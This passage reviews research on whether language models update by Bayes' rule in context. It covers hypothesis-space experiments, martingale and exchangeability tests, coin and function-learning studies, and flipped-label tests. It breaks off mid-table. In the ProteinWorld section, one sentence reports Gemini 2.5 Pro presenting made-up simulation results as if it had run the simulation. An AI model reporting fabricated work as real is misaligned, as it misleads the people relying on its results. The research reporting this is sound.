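In another test, the correct outputs were ordinary answers, such as antonyms or French translations, spelled backwards. Llama-3-8B reversed the word in the question more often than it reversed the correct answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that reversing a given word is the more common task. The test requires a model to combine two familiar operations, and Llama-3-8B seems to have defaulted to the simpler one even though the examples contradicted it.

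### Thresholds, intervals and the measure κ

An experiment can distinguish a missing rule from an improbable one only if the two produce different behaviour. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such an experiment, the Structural Revision Environment. It has 16 ordered positions, each with a label of 0 or 1. The learner sees one position and its label at a time, for up to 40 steps, and 8 per cent of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong.

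The simple rules are thresholds. A threshold at 4 gives label 1 to positions 4 to 16 and label 0 to the rest. The richer rules are intervals. An interval from 4 to 11 gives label 1 only to those eight positions. These two rules disagree only at positions 12 to 16, so an interval looks like a threshold with a run of anomalies at the top.

Those anomalies have other possible explanations. In the full environment, 40 per cent of sequences follow a plain threshold, 25 per cent follow an interval, 20 per cent follow a threshold with one or two positions that permanently break the rule, and 15 per cent follow a threshold that moves partway through. There are 7,352 possible configurations, few enough to calculate the exact Bayesian answer by going through them all.

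The central measurement uses pairs of histories with the same number of anomalies in different places. Suppose the threshold is at 4. In one history, positions 12, 14 and 15 have the unexpected label, which an interval ending at 11 would explain. In the other, the unexpected labels are at positions 2, 7 and 9, and no interval explains them. The learner predicts the label at position 13, which is in neither history. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if a Bayesian learner that considers only thresholds would make almost the same prediction after both histories, while one that also considers intervals would make clearly different predictions. They collected 400 pairs for each number of anomalous positions from one to five.

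Their measure, κ, compares the learner's change of prediction with the exact one:

κ = (learner's log-odds after the interval history − its log-odds after the other history) / (the same difference for the exact Bayesian)

Both log-odds are for the label that the interval predicts. If the exact Bayesian's log-odds rose from −2 to 2 and the learner's only from −1 to 0, κ would be 1/4. These changes correspond to probabilities rising from 12 to 88 per cent for the Bayesian and from 27 to 50 per cent for the learner.

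A small prior for intervals lowers κ at first, but the effect fades quickly. Reducing the prior from 0.25 to 0.005 lowers the interval family's log odds by 4.2 nats. Each of the first two repeated anomalies that fit an interval raises its log odds over a list of exceptions by about 2.75 nats, so two of them more than offset the lower prior. With three anomalous positions, every Bayesian with a prior of at least 0.005 has a κ above 0.80.

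Li and colleagues measured κ in 14 language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With three anomalous positions, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43. The researchers tested each model on the sequence alone, after eight demonstration sequences that followed thresholds, and after eight drawn from the full mixture, using three formats in each case. None of the resulting 126 curves of κ against the number of anomalies matched the curve of a Bayesian learner, whatever its prior for intervals.

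### The missing step at the interval's edge

A low κ could still mean that the model has the interval family among its hypotheses but gives each anomaly too little weight. Where the predictions change is more informative than κ. Li and colleagues compared sequences generated by an interval with matched sequences generated by a threshold at the interval's lower end. Both sequences in a pair showed the same positions and had the same labels corrupted.

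In response to the anomalies, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses include intervals changes its predictions only above the interval's upper end, because the interval and threshold rules agree below it. Its log-odds therefore jump at the upper end, by about one nat for any prior between 0.005 and 0.25. A Bayesian learner without intervals can account for the anomalies only by moving the threshold. Its log-odds don't jump, because a higher threshold changes the expected labels both above that point and well below it.

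| Learner | κ | Jump at the edge | Change well below the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, interval prior 0.25 | 1 throughout | about 1.1 nats | none |
| Bayesian, interval prior 0.02 | 0.35 with one anomalous position, rising to 1.00 | about 1 nat | none |
| Bayesian, interval prior zero | 0 | none | large |
| 14 language models | 0.09 to 0.43 with three anomalous positions | none detected | 0.5 to 2.6 nats |

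The language models' predictions showed no detectable jump at the edge, and they changed substantially well below it. A low prior for the interval family could make a jump too small to detect, but it wouldn't change predictions at positions where the interval and the threshold agree. The models look much more like a learner that lacks the interval family than one that gives it a low prior.

The models did differ from a Bayesian with a zero prior. Their κ was positive, while the Bayesian's is zero because it responds to the presence of anomalies and not to their arrangement. Li and colleagues found that, when the context included demonstrations, the models' response faded smoothly with distance from the nearest anomaly. This could produce a positive κ even if the models didn't represent an interval, because the position tested lies among the anomalies in one history and away from them in the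 other. Müller and colleagues' network did something similar when it copied the nearest example. Without demonstrations, nearly all the models changed their predictions by about the same amount at every position, as if they were responding only to one label becoming more common.

The models' updates also depended on how surprising the latest label was, beyond what that label implied about the rules. Li and colleagues put this extra dependence at 0.10 to 0.19, versus at most 0.02 for a Bayesian learner with the wrong prior. So the models weren't simply threshold learners that updated correctly.

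The result concerns the hypotheses that affect these models' next-token predictions in this format, not the rules they could apply on request, so it does not establish that they have no concept of an interval. The prompt specified only that each line gives a position and its label, whereas the Bayesian standard was built with all four kinds of sequence and the exact rate of wrong labels.

The 14 models are also not fully independent, since they are successive training stages of three families, two of which share a base model. Two versions of Qwen 3 8B, from a different developer, gave similar results, although κ for one reached 0.68 with five anomalous positions. These results don't show how well models much larger than these would perform.

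### When a richer family is worth its cost

Using a narrow set of hypotheses can also be sensible. Li and colleagues gave learners a choice between keeping a threshold predictor, paying a small price to patch one position, and paying more to switch to a predictor that includes intervals. They could also wait for another label. Once an interval is well established, switching beats patching if

n × g × H > difference in price

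Here n is the number of positions that the interval explains and no patch covers, g is the expected loss per round at each one, and H is the number of rounds left. With two positions, a loss of 0.1 nats each and 30 rounds left, switching saves up to 6 nats more than patching. With five rounds left, it saves at most 1 nat more. The same evidence can therefore justify either choice, depending on how many rounds are left, and a late switch doesn't by itself show that the learner lacked the richer family or gave it low probability.

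Small transformers trained on this game came within 0.04 to 0.09 nats per game of a near-optimal player, but the language models did not. At the points where switching was best, the language models' label predictions had already moved towards the interval in 53 to 65 per cent of cases, yet ten of the 13 models tested never made switching their most probable choice. Describing all four kinds of sequence in the prompt made most models more likely to switch, but the increase was no larger after an interval than after a matched threshold. For Qwen 3 8B, the probability of switching rose from 1.5 to 71 per cent in either case.

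Only three models had room to reason before they answered. When the prompt stated how much switching would gain per round, all three weighed this gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions, which most of the models had failed to do without reasoning. When the gain had to be worked out from the observations, only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning, and its probability of switching was at most 6 percentage points higher after an interval than after a matched threshold. One small model is weak evidence about reasoning in general, and newer models may well do better.

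### Training a family away and back

Li and colleagues also used the environment to track a hypothesis as it became improbable. They took small transformers trained on the full mixture, with intervals in 25 per cent of sequences, and trained them for another 20,000 steps without intervals. The prior for intervals implied by the models' predictions fell from 0.25 to 10^−7.4, or about one in 25 million. The shortfall defined earlier grew from 1.6 bits to 24.6.

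The transformers still behaved like Bayesians with the new prior. Their κ stayed within 0.03 of the corresponding curve. On interval sequences, they changed their predictions seven steps later than a Bayesian with the original prior, but no later than one with the new prior. The evidence for an interval also remained in the network. A linear readout of its internal activations explained 84 per cent of the variance in the correct log-odds, down from 90.

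When the researchers restored the original training data, the prior and the speed of response recovered within 200 to 600 steps. A transformer that had never trained on intervals had a κ of zero from the start, along with all the other signs of a zero prior. Neither network had seen an interval recently, but the first still gave the interval family a low, nonzero prior.

When Li and colleagues trained the networks to maximize the probability assigned to the observed label, instead of minimizing log loss, the networks' log-odds became eight to ten times larger, but the implied prior did not change. Someone looking only at the confidence of the predictions might have mistaken this for a change in the prior over rules.

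The collapse was much milder in language models. The researchers trained small add-on sets of weights for OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, using 16,384 sequences with or without intervals. Leaving the intervals out lowered the implied prior from 0.35 to about 0.17. This training was far shorter, at 512 steps, and each condition was run only once, so the result doesn't settle whether language models would retain a family left out of training or had just begun to lose it.

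## Tests of whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Li and colleagues could calculate the correct Bayesian answer because they had designed the environment that produced the data. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, so researchers either check whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian's must be whatever its prior, or compare the model's answer with the correct one on a problem whose posterior is known. Either test could use a hypothesis far from the model's prior, but the published ones mostly use ordinary coins, curves and animals.

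### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A learner's predictions are exchangeable if they give the same observations the same probability in any order. Take the learner that considers every coin bias equally likely, so that its probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1) / (n + 2). Its probability for two heads followed by a tail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

and for a tail followed by two heads it is

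1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

A Bayesian that treats examples as independent given the hypothesis makes exchangeable predictions, meaning that it assigns a sequence of examples the same probability in any order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, conversely, a learner whose predictions are exchangeable for sequences of every length behaves like a Bayesian with some prior. His theorem doesn't restrict the prior.

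The martingale property is a weaker requirement that follows from exchangeability. It means that a learner can't change its forecast, on average, by making up data for itself. After two heads and a tail, the learner above gives heads a probability of 0.6. Suppose it now generates the fourth toss from its own prediction and adds the result to the record. With probability 0.6 the toss is heads and the next prediction rises to 0.667, and with probability 0.4 it is tails and the prediction falls to 0.5. The average is

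0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

so the forecast for the fifth toss equals the forecast for the fourth. If a learner overreacted to heads and went to 0.8 instead of 0.667, the average would be 0.68. Its forecast would have drifted upwards although it had received no new information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes introduced this test for language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They illustrate why drift matters with the example of a clinical trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, a company uses a language model to fill in the missing 50 results and decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it generates results, its prediction for a patient depends on whether that patient comes first or last, even though the order is arbitrary.

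### The first martingale tests

The researchers gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, data from a known source and had each model continue the sequence many times. They then checked whether the continuations drifted more than a reference Bayesian model's would by chance. The data were coin tosses with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, numbers from a normal distribution, and short text records of patients in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7.

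With 50 observed tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. On the normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient records, both failed.

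Falck and colleagues also tested how fast uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. They estimated each model's uncertainty about a fair coin from the spread of its continuations. The spread shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

The paper concludes that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They do rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models, which are now old. The long continuations are weaker evidence than they look, however, because a model can drift off the task as it generates text. If it had a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each toss, it would drift in 22 per cent of continuations of 25 tosses and in 63 per cent of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues prefer short continuations for the same general reason. A model that drifts while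 generating its own data may still learn well from data it is given.

The test is also designed to be insensitive to the prior, so it provides almost no evidence about how distance from the prior affects learning. In one coin experiment, the researchers compared two reference Bayesians, one with a uniform prior and one that initially expected heads only about 8 per cent of the time. After 50 tosses, their acceptable ranges were practically identical. This makes the test fair to models with unknown priors, but it also means the true coin was never far enough from either prior for the prior to matter.

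### What dependence on order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They measure the extra log loss relative to a Bayesian and split it exactly in two:

average extra loss of one ordering = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of using a single ordering

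The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's predictions over many orderings of the same examples. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.7 with the tosses in one order and 0.5 with them in another. The model fails the exchangeability test, but its averaged prediction is 0.6, so the first term is zero and all the extra loss comes from the order. That loss is 0.033 bits for the first ordering and 0.029 for the second, averaging about 0.03 bits per prediction.

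After 256 tosses, the extra loss of Qwen2.5 7B was 0.020 bits on coins and 0.039 bits on a source with four symbols. The 14B version's extra loss was 0.011 and 0.022 bits. (Chlon and colleagues mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions to rule out extreme losses.) The 7B model did worse on regression, where it had to continue a list of numerical pairs. Its extra loss on the next digit was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

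After 256 tosses, though, almost any sensible learner agrees with a Bayesian. A predictor that reports the observed frequency of heads does about as well, so agreement at that point is hardly evidence for Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with fewer examples. After four examples from the four-symbol source, the 7B model's averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than to the observed frequencies by 0.76 bits, mainly because observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, while the model gave it some. The four-example result is better evidence, but the model's divergence from the Bayesian prediction was also largest there, at 0.12 bits compared with 0.005 after 256 examples.

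An experiment by Chlon and colleagues shows that a model can become more consistent without predicting better. Transformers receive information about the position of each token, and the researchers altered it in Qwen2.5 7B so that the position count restarted with every example. This cut the variation between orderings by a factor of 21, bringing the model far closer to exchangeable, but made its predictions slightly worse, raising the loss from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

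On ordinary benchmarks, averaging predictions over different orderings of the context reduced the loss by varying amounts. For multiple-choice exam questions with eight demonstrations, averaging over 16 orderings lowered the 7B model's loss by only 0.002 nats. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every ordering. In question answering from retrieved passages, averaging reduced the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

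### Whether stated probabilities fit together

The tests so far use next-token probabilities, but researchers can also ask a model to state its probabilities and check them against the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with 30 sets of related questions about future events. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 per cent probability that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of the Donbas on a certain date, and an 80 per cent probability that it would control at least 75 per cent. The second event can't be more probable, because the first happens whenever the second does. Someone could therefore make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, by selling the model a bet that pays one dollar on the second event for 80 cents and buying the same bet on the first for 60 cents.

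Such contradictions appeared in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10 per cent of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from the same developer, in one of the 30. In that setup, the models had their earlier answers in context and could fit later ones to them. Some of the difference may also be noise, because the researchers sampled each answer with some randomness and counted every deviation, however small.

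The inconsistency between conversations makes a model's prior harder to define. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 per cent probability to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10 per cent when the question referred to a four-figure death toll. The difference is 1.8 bits of log-odds for the same event. Wording alone could therefore easily shift an estimate of a model's prior for a hypothesis by a bit or two.

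Models' stated probabilities can also be used to check directly whether they update by Bayes' rule. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for their own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied the two, and measured how far the models' stated posteriors were from the result. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. A test like this could use a very low prior, but because it supplies the hypotheses, it can't show whether a model would have thought of the right one.

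### Why consistency and reach come apart

A learner can fail all of these consistency tests and still reach a hypothesis far from its prior. Suppose it gives every second example half its proper weight. Its predictions then depend on the order of the examples, so it isn't exchangeable. If the true rule has a prior of one in a million and each example provides 3.82 bits, as in the sharp examples considered earlier, this learner needs seven examples instead of the six it would need with proper weighting.

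To reach a hypothesis far from its prior, a model must accumulate enough evidence to outweigh the hypothesis's low initial probability. A violation of exchangeability shows that something distorts this total, but not in which direction or by how much. Drift could even move a model towards the right hypothesis by chance.

A learner can also pass these tests perfectly and still be unable to learn the truth. The learner that knows only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, follows Bayes' rule exactly. Its predictions are exchangeable and never drift, but it will never settle on a bias of 0.6. De Finetti's theorem allows this because the prior it guarantees may give zero probability to any hypothesis, including the true one. Of the checks that Falck and colleagues used, only the one on shrinking uncertainty might reveal the problem, because this learner's beliefs would jump to one of two values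 instead of narrowing gradually.

Some networks make the same predictions whatever the order of their examples, simply because of how they are built. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without position information, and reordering the tosses changed their predictions only by rounding error. Müller and colleagues' transformers are also built this way, so they would have passed any test that only shuffled their examples, even though they couldn't count identical ones.

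### Coins with a known answer

Researchers need a problem with a known posterior to learn more about the prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first measured the models' predictions before showing them any tosses. They compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model they tested was biased towards heads.

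Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which kept giving heads a probability of around 60 to 80 per cent whatever percentage the prompt specified. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed on the same side. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made no substantial difference.

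Example tosses worked better than a description of the coin. Three tosses significantly improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, although even 100 didn't bring them fully into line with the coin's bias. The untuned models could represent a coin that favoured tails, since a run of tosses moved them towards it, but the sentence describing that coin had almost no effect. This makes it harder to use a plain statement to test whether a model has a hypothesis.

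Gupta and colleagues also estimated how much weight models give to older tosses. They used a coin that landed on heads 75 per cent of the time for 50 tosses and 25 per cent of the time for the next 50. Their learner keeps a count α for heads and a count β for tails, which start at values set by the prior, and predicts heads with probability α / (α + β). At each toss, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up:

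α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.88. The total weight of all past tosses can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is about 11 tosses for Mistral and 1.4 for Gemma.

The paper attributes most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but that is hard to reconcile with a memory of 1.4 tosses. However, the coin changed during the sequence. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also give old tosses less weight, so these values may partly reflect a reasonable response to this sequence. They don't show that the models would discount old tosses as quickly with a stable coin.

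How forgetting would affect an improbable hypothesis depends on whether the prior fades too. In this formula it does, because the factor γ shrinks the starting counts along with the old tosses. The table applies the same kind of forgetting, with Llama 3.1 8B's γ of 0.88, to the log-odds of a rule with a prior of one in a million. It shows how many examples the rule needs to become as probable as its rival on average.

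| What fades | Examples at 0.95 against 0.05 | Examples at 0.6 against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 171 |
| Old examples and the prior | 4 | 25 |
| Old examples only | 8 | never |

If forgetting reduces the influence of the prior as well as the examples, it helps the improbable rule, although with weak examples the rule's posterior levels off at about 66 per cent. If forgetting affects only the examples, weak ones can't accumulate enough evidence to overcome the prior, however many there are. A hypothesis in the model's space would then be unreachable in practice. Anyone who only added more weak examples would conclude that the hypothesis was missing, as they would under the sublinear law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. The coin experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of forgetting, because the models' initial bias towards heads was mild and a few tosses would have outweighed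 it either way.

### Learning functions from examples

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole functions rather than a single unknown number, such as a coin's bias. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel that determines how smooth its functions tend to be. The researchers used two kinds of kernel, one that produces very smooth curves and one that produces very jagged ones. Because they knew the kernel, they could compute the Bayesian prediction for each new input.

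The models were given up to 49 noisy points from a function of one to four inputs and predicted the next output. The errors of three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, generally approached those of the Bayesian reference as the number of points grew. They were also well below the expected error of copying the output of the nearest earlier input. That may be weak evidence of learning, because the function values and the noise have the same variance under the paper's stated settings, so copying a neighbour could do no better on average than always predicting zero. On some quickly varying functions, the models beat the Bayesian reference after a few points. No predictor can beat the correct posterior on average, so either the reference was imperfect or the difference was due to chance.

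Akata and colleagues then tried to infer the models' own prior over functions by calculating which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. For functions of one input, this was the jagged kernel, even when the true functions were smooth. But the method is biased towards jagged kernels, because they give wider ranges of plausible outputs and so penalise errors less. When the researchers tested it on predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, it classified those as jagged too. After they corrected for this bias, the models' predictions sometimes fitted smooth kernels better, though they still fitted functions that vary over short distances better than functions that vary over long ones. With three or four inputs, the smooth kernel fitted better even without the correction.

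Further training of a small set of added weights on smooth functions made the models' predictions more probable under smooth kernels and reduced their errors. So training can change this prior, whatever its exact form. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing functions that are more and less probable under a model's prior. But smooth curves are among the most familiar functions, and the models learned them from a few dozen points, so the results don't extend to functions that training would have made very improbable.

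### Weighing hypotheses stated in the prompt

All of these experiments used immediate predictions, except some of those with stated probabilities. Filbry and colleagues tested whether reasoning and running code improve updating. In their ProteinWorld, a model must identify a protein from measurements in a fictional science. The prompt lists eight proteins with invented names and gives each a prior probability. It also specifies how eight hidden attributes are distributed in each protein and how the results of six possible experiments depend on those attributes. After every experiment, the model states a new probability for each protein.

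In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the correct posterior takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In a small example with four equally probable proteins, an attribute has the value −1.466. The normal distributions in the prompt give that value a density of 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

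0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out two proteins but gave Xylocorein a probability of only 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. The measurement favoured Xylocorein by 4.9 bits, but the model updated by only 0.85 bits. A low prior can't explain this, because the prompt set equal priors. The model clearly underweighted the evidence, but this is a single case, and in other cases models put too much probability on the leading protein. With reasoning, the same model wrote out the densities and gave Xylocorein 0.967.

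The full tests covered five worlds and 40 hidden proteins. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a Bayesian that chose its own experiments and updated exactly. Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than the Bayesian did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors and answers cut off when a model reached its token limit. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

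In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another in ways that leave no formula for the posterior, so estimating it requires a simulation that draws many random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no means of running one, so it reported made-up results as if it had. The table shows its answers for one example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
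|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

When the researchers told it not to simulate, the model reasoned from average values and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42 per cent. If it used those zeros as its new prior, no later experiment could raise them. Careless reasoning can thus rule out a plausible hypothesis. When the model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and its answers were within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference. With code, it also matched the Bayesian across the full test.

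These results show strong calculation by models that newer ones have already overtaken, but they don't test whether a model can reach distant hypotheses. The prompt lists all eight fictional proteins, along with their priors and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. If the proteins start out equally probable, the odds against the right one are 7 to 1, a shortfall of 2.8 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million rule. The method, multiplying priors by normal densities, is standard textbook material.

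By contrast, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in Dalal and colleagues' test, where the model had to find the pattern itself. GPT-4o is older and lacks the training that newer reasoning models receive, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they are consistent with reasoning helping more when the hypotheses are already written down than when the model has to find them.

### Adding hypotheses to the list

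Filbry and colleagues' other environment, a game of 20 Questions, does require the model to come up with hypotheses. The answer is one of 40 animals, and the model may ask any yes-or-no question. Nobody can list every animal, so the experimenters' program keeps a list of candidates the model has proposed. After each question, the model judges how well each candidate fits all the answers so far.

The researchers had no external standard for these judgments, so they built one from the model's own answers to single questions. Suppose the model gives each of ten observed answers a probability of 1 if the animal is a coyote and 0.9 if it is a dhole (an Asian wild dog). The dhole should then end up with about a third of the coyote's probability, since 0.9^10 is 0.35. A model that judges both to fit equally well is inconsistent. Without reasoning, models soon drifted far from this standard, and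 the weaker ones ended with almost no probability on the right animal. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. As with the other consistency tests, a model could score perfectly while being wrong about the animals.

An animal missing from the first list of hypotheses has a prior of zero, so strict Bayesian updating could never add it. Filbry and colleagues therefore have the model propose new candidates after every question, given all the answers so far, and add them to the list. They acknowledge that this departs from Bayes' rule but consider it essential.

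Reasoning models can do this without the experimenters' program. In a separate comparison, Filbry and colleagues asked three reasoning models to keep a short list of possible animals in mind, replace it as answers came in and choose the most informative question. The models identified the animal about as often as they did with BED-LLM, a published system that manages the list and the probabilities outside the model. A reasoning model can therefore bring in a candidate that wasn't on its earlier list, which wouldn't be possible with a fixed list of hypotheses.

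However, a model can still recall animals that aren't on the list. The 40 answers included the zebra, the platypus and the uakari, a South American monkey, all real animals that a model can name once the clues point to them. The game never required the model to construct an animal from the clues alone.

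## Examples that contradict what the model has learned

Researchers create examples that contradict a model's training by flipping every label in an ordinary classification task, so that enthusiastic reviews are labelled "negative" and scathing ones "positive". To follow these examples, the model has to abandon a strong default, whereas nothing in its training favoured a different answer when the clues in 20 Questions pointed to a platypus.

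The flipped rule is hardly novel. It can be stated in one short sentence, and a model that can already classify reviews only has to swap two words. The rule is difficult because nearly all text uses "positive" for favourable opinions. A flipped-label test therefore measures how a model handles a rule that conflicts with what it has learned, and gives little evidence about how it handles rules absent from its training.

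Each example in the flipped-label test also provides strong evidence, because the normal and flipped rules disagree on every review. If each rule assigns its predicted label with 90% probability, every flipped example favours the flipped rule by 3.17 bits. Seven such examples would be enough to outweigh a one-in-a-million prior on the flipped rule.

### Random labels and the noise hypothesis

The first experiments used random labels, which follow no rule. Min and colleagues found that these lowered accuracy only slightly, and suggested that models don't learn new tasks from examples at all. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models on nine tasks, and recorded the probability of the correct label as well as the accuracy, at every number of examples that fitted in the context.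 In the largest model, LLaMA 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80 nats.

Kossen and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples, did not measure probabilities, tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models may have been close to guessing anyway.

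One would expect the first two reasons from Bayes' rule. Random labels support the hypothesis that the labels are noise, rather than the opinion rule or its opposite. Each random label favours noise over the opinion rule by 0.74 bits on average, so a noise hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand needs about 14 examples to become as probable as the opinion rule. As noise becomes more probable, the predictions move towards 50 per cent, but the opinion rule's label can remain slightly more likely than the alternative. Accuracy then hardly changes, while the probabilities get much worse.

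### Size and instruction tuning

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) systematically flipped the labels of the examples. They used six tasks with two labels each and gave 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50 per cent.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with normal examples to 22.5 per cent when the examples' labels were flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

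Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a default emerges with scale. Comparisons between model families are weaker evidence for this, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, behaved like a small one, and the size of text-davinci-002 is not public. Google's three PaLM models are a better comparison because they differ only in size. Their lowest score with fully flipped labels was 31 per cent.

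Instruction tuning made the models better at learning a mapping from examples, but worse at learning one that contradicted the usual meaning of the labels. With the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the untuned one. With flipped labels, none of the tuned models followed the examples more often than they would have by guessing. This looks more like a stronger reliance on the labels' usual meanings than a general loss of sensitivity to evidence.

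A model's first prediction doesn't reveal how strong its default is. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, illustrate this with a learner that starts with a count α for the usual label and β for the new one, and adds 1 to β for every example with the new label. After n such examples, it gives the new label a probability of

(β + n) / (α + β + n)

| Examples with the new label | α = 0.3, β = 0.01 | α = 3, β = 0.1 |
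|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 77% | 27% |
| 3 | 91% | 51% |

Both learners start at odds of 30 to 1 against the new label, but the second's prior is equivalent to ten times as much data. Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models switch to the new label faster because their training spreads probability over more labels, which leaves a smaller total count for any two. They chose the counts for illustration and didn't fit them to a model, so this is only a possible explanation.

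### Predictions that level off

Kossen and colleagues also ran flipped-label tests, and their results contradict the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Even the smaller models shifted their probabilities, and many accuracies were well above chance when scored against the flipped labels. But the models remained less certain than they were with normal labels. In LLaMA 2 70B with a full context, prediction entropy was 0.10 to 1.00 nats higher, depending on the task. The largest gap was on a task with four news topics, where the maximum possible entropy is 1.39 nats.

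More importantly, the predictions also levelled off. Kossen and colleagues argue that more examples probably wouldn't close the gap, and that training has a permanent effect that examples can't overcome. They couldn't test this with more examples because the contexts were already full.

The models had less trouble with mappings that were new but did not contradict what they had learned. The researchers gave the same models private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked which of the two had written each one. The training data cannot have contained this mapping, but all except one of the models did better than chance. The models also learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the normal labels but faster than the flipped ones. They learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse.

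The levelling off may occur because old examples lose their influence. Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through some contexts and from flipped to normal in others. By the end, the models had seen equal numbers of each, but their predictions favoured whichever kind came last. If old examples lose influence and the default doesn't, the total evidence from examples is limited, however many the context contains. However, a learner who thought the labelling rule might change would also favour recent examples, as with the changing coin that Gupta and colleagues used.

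### A measure that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) concludes in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't flip their labels from a few examples. The study covers eight models and eight tasks, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition.

Any model would score zero on this measure, even one that followed the flipped rule perfectly, because the measure counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. If a review is truly positive, its flipped label is negative, so no prediction can match both. The tasks with three or four labels rotate them, so the two labels differ there as well.

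The table gives the share of answers that match the flipped label on SST-2, a set of film reviews. SST-2 has two labels, so every answer that doesn't match the original label matches the flipped one. The share is therefore 100 per cent minus the accuracy reported in the accuracy tables.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
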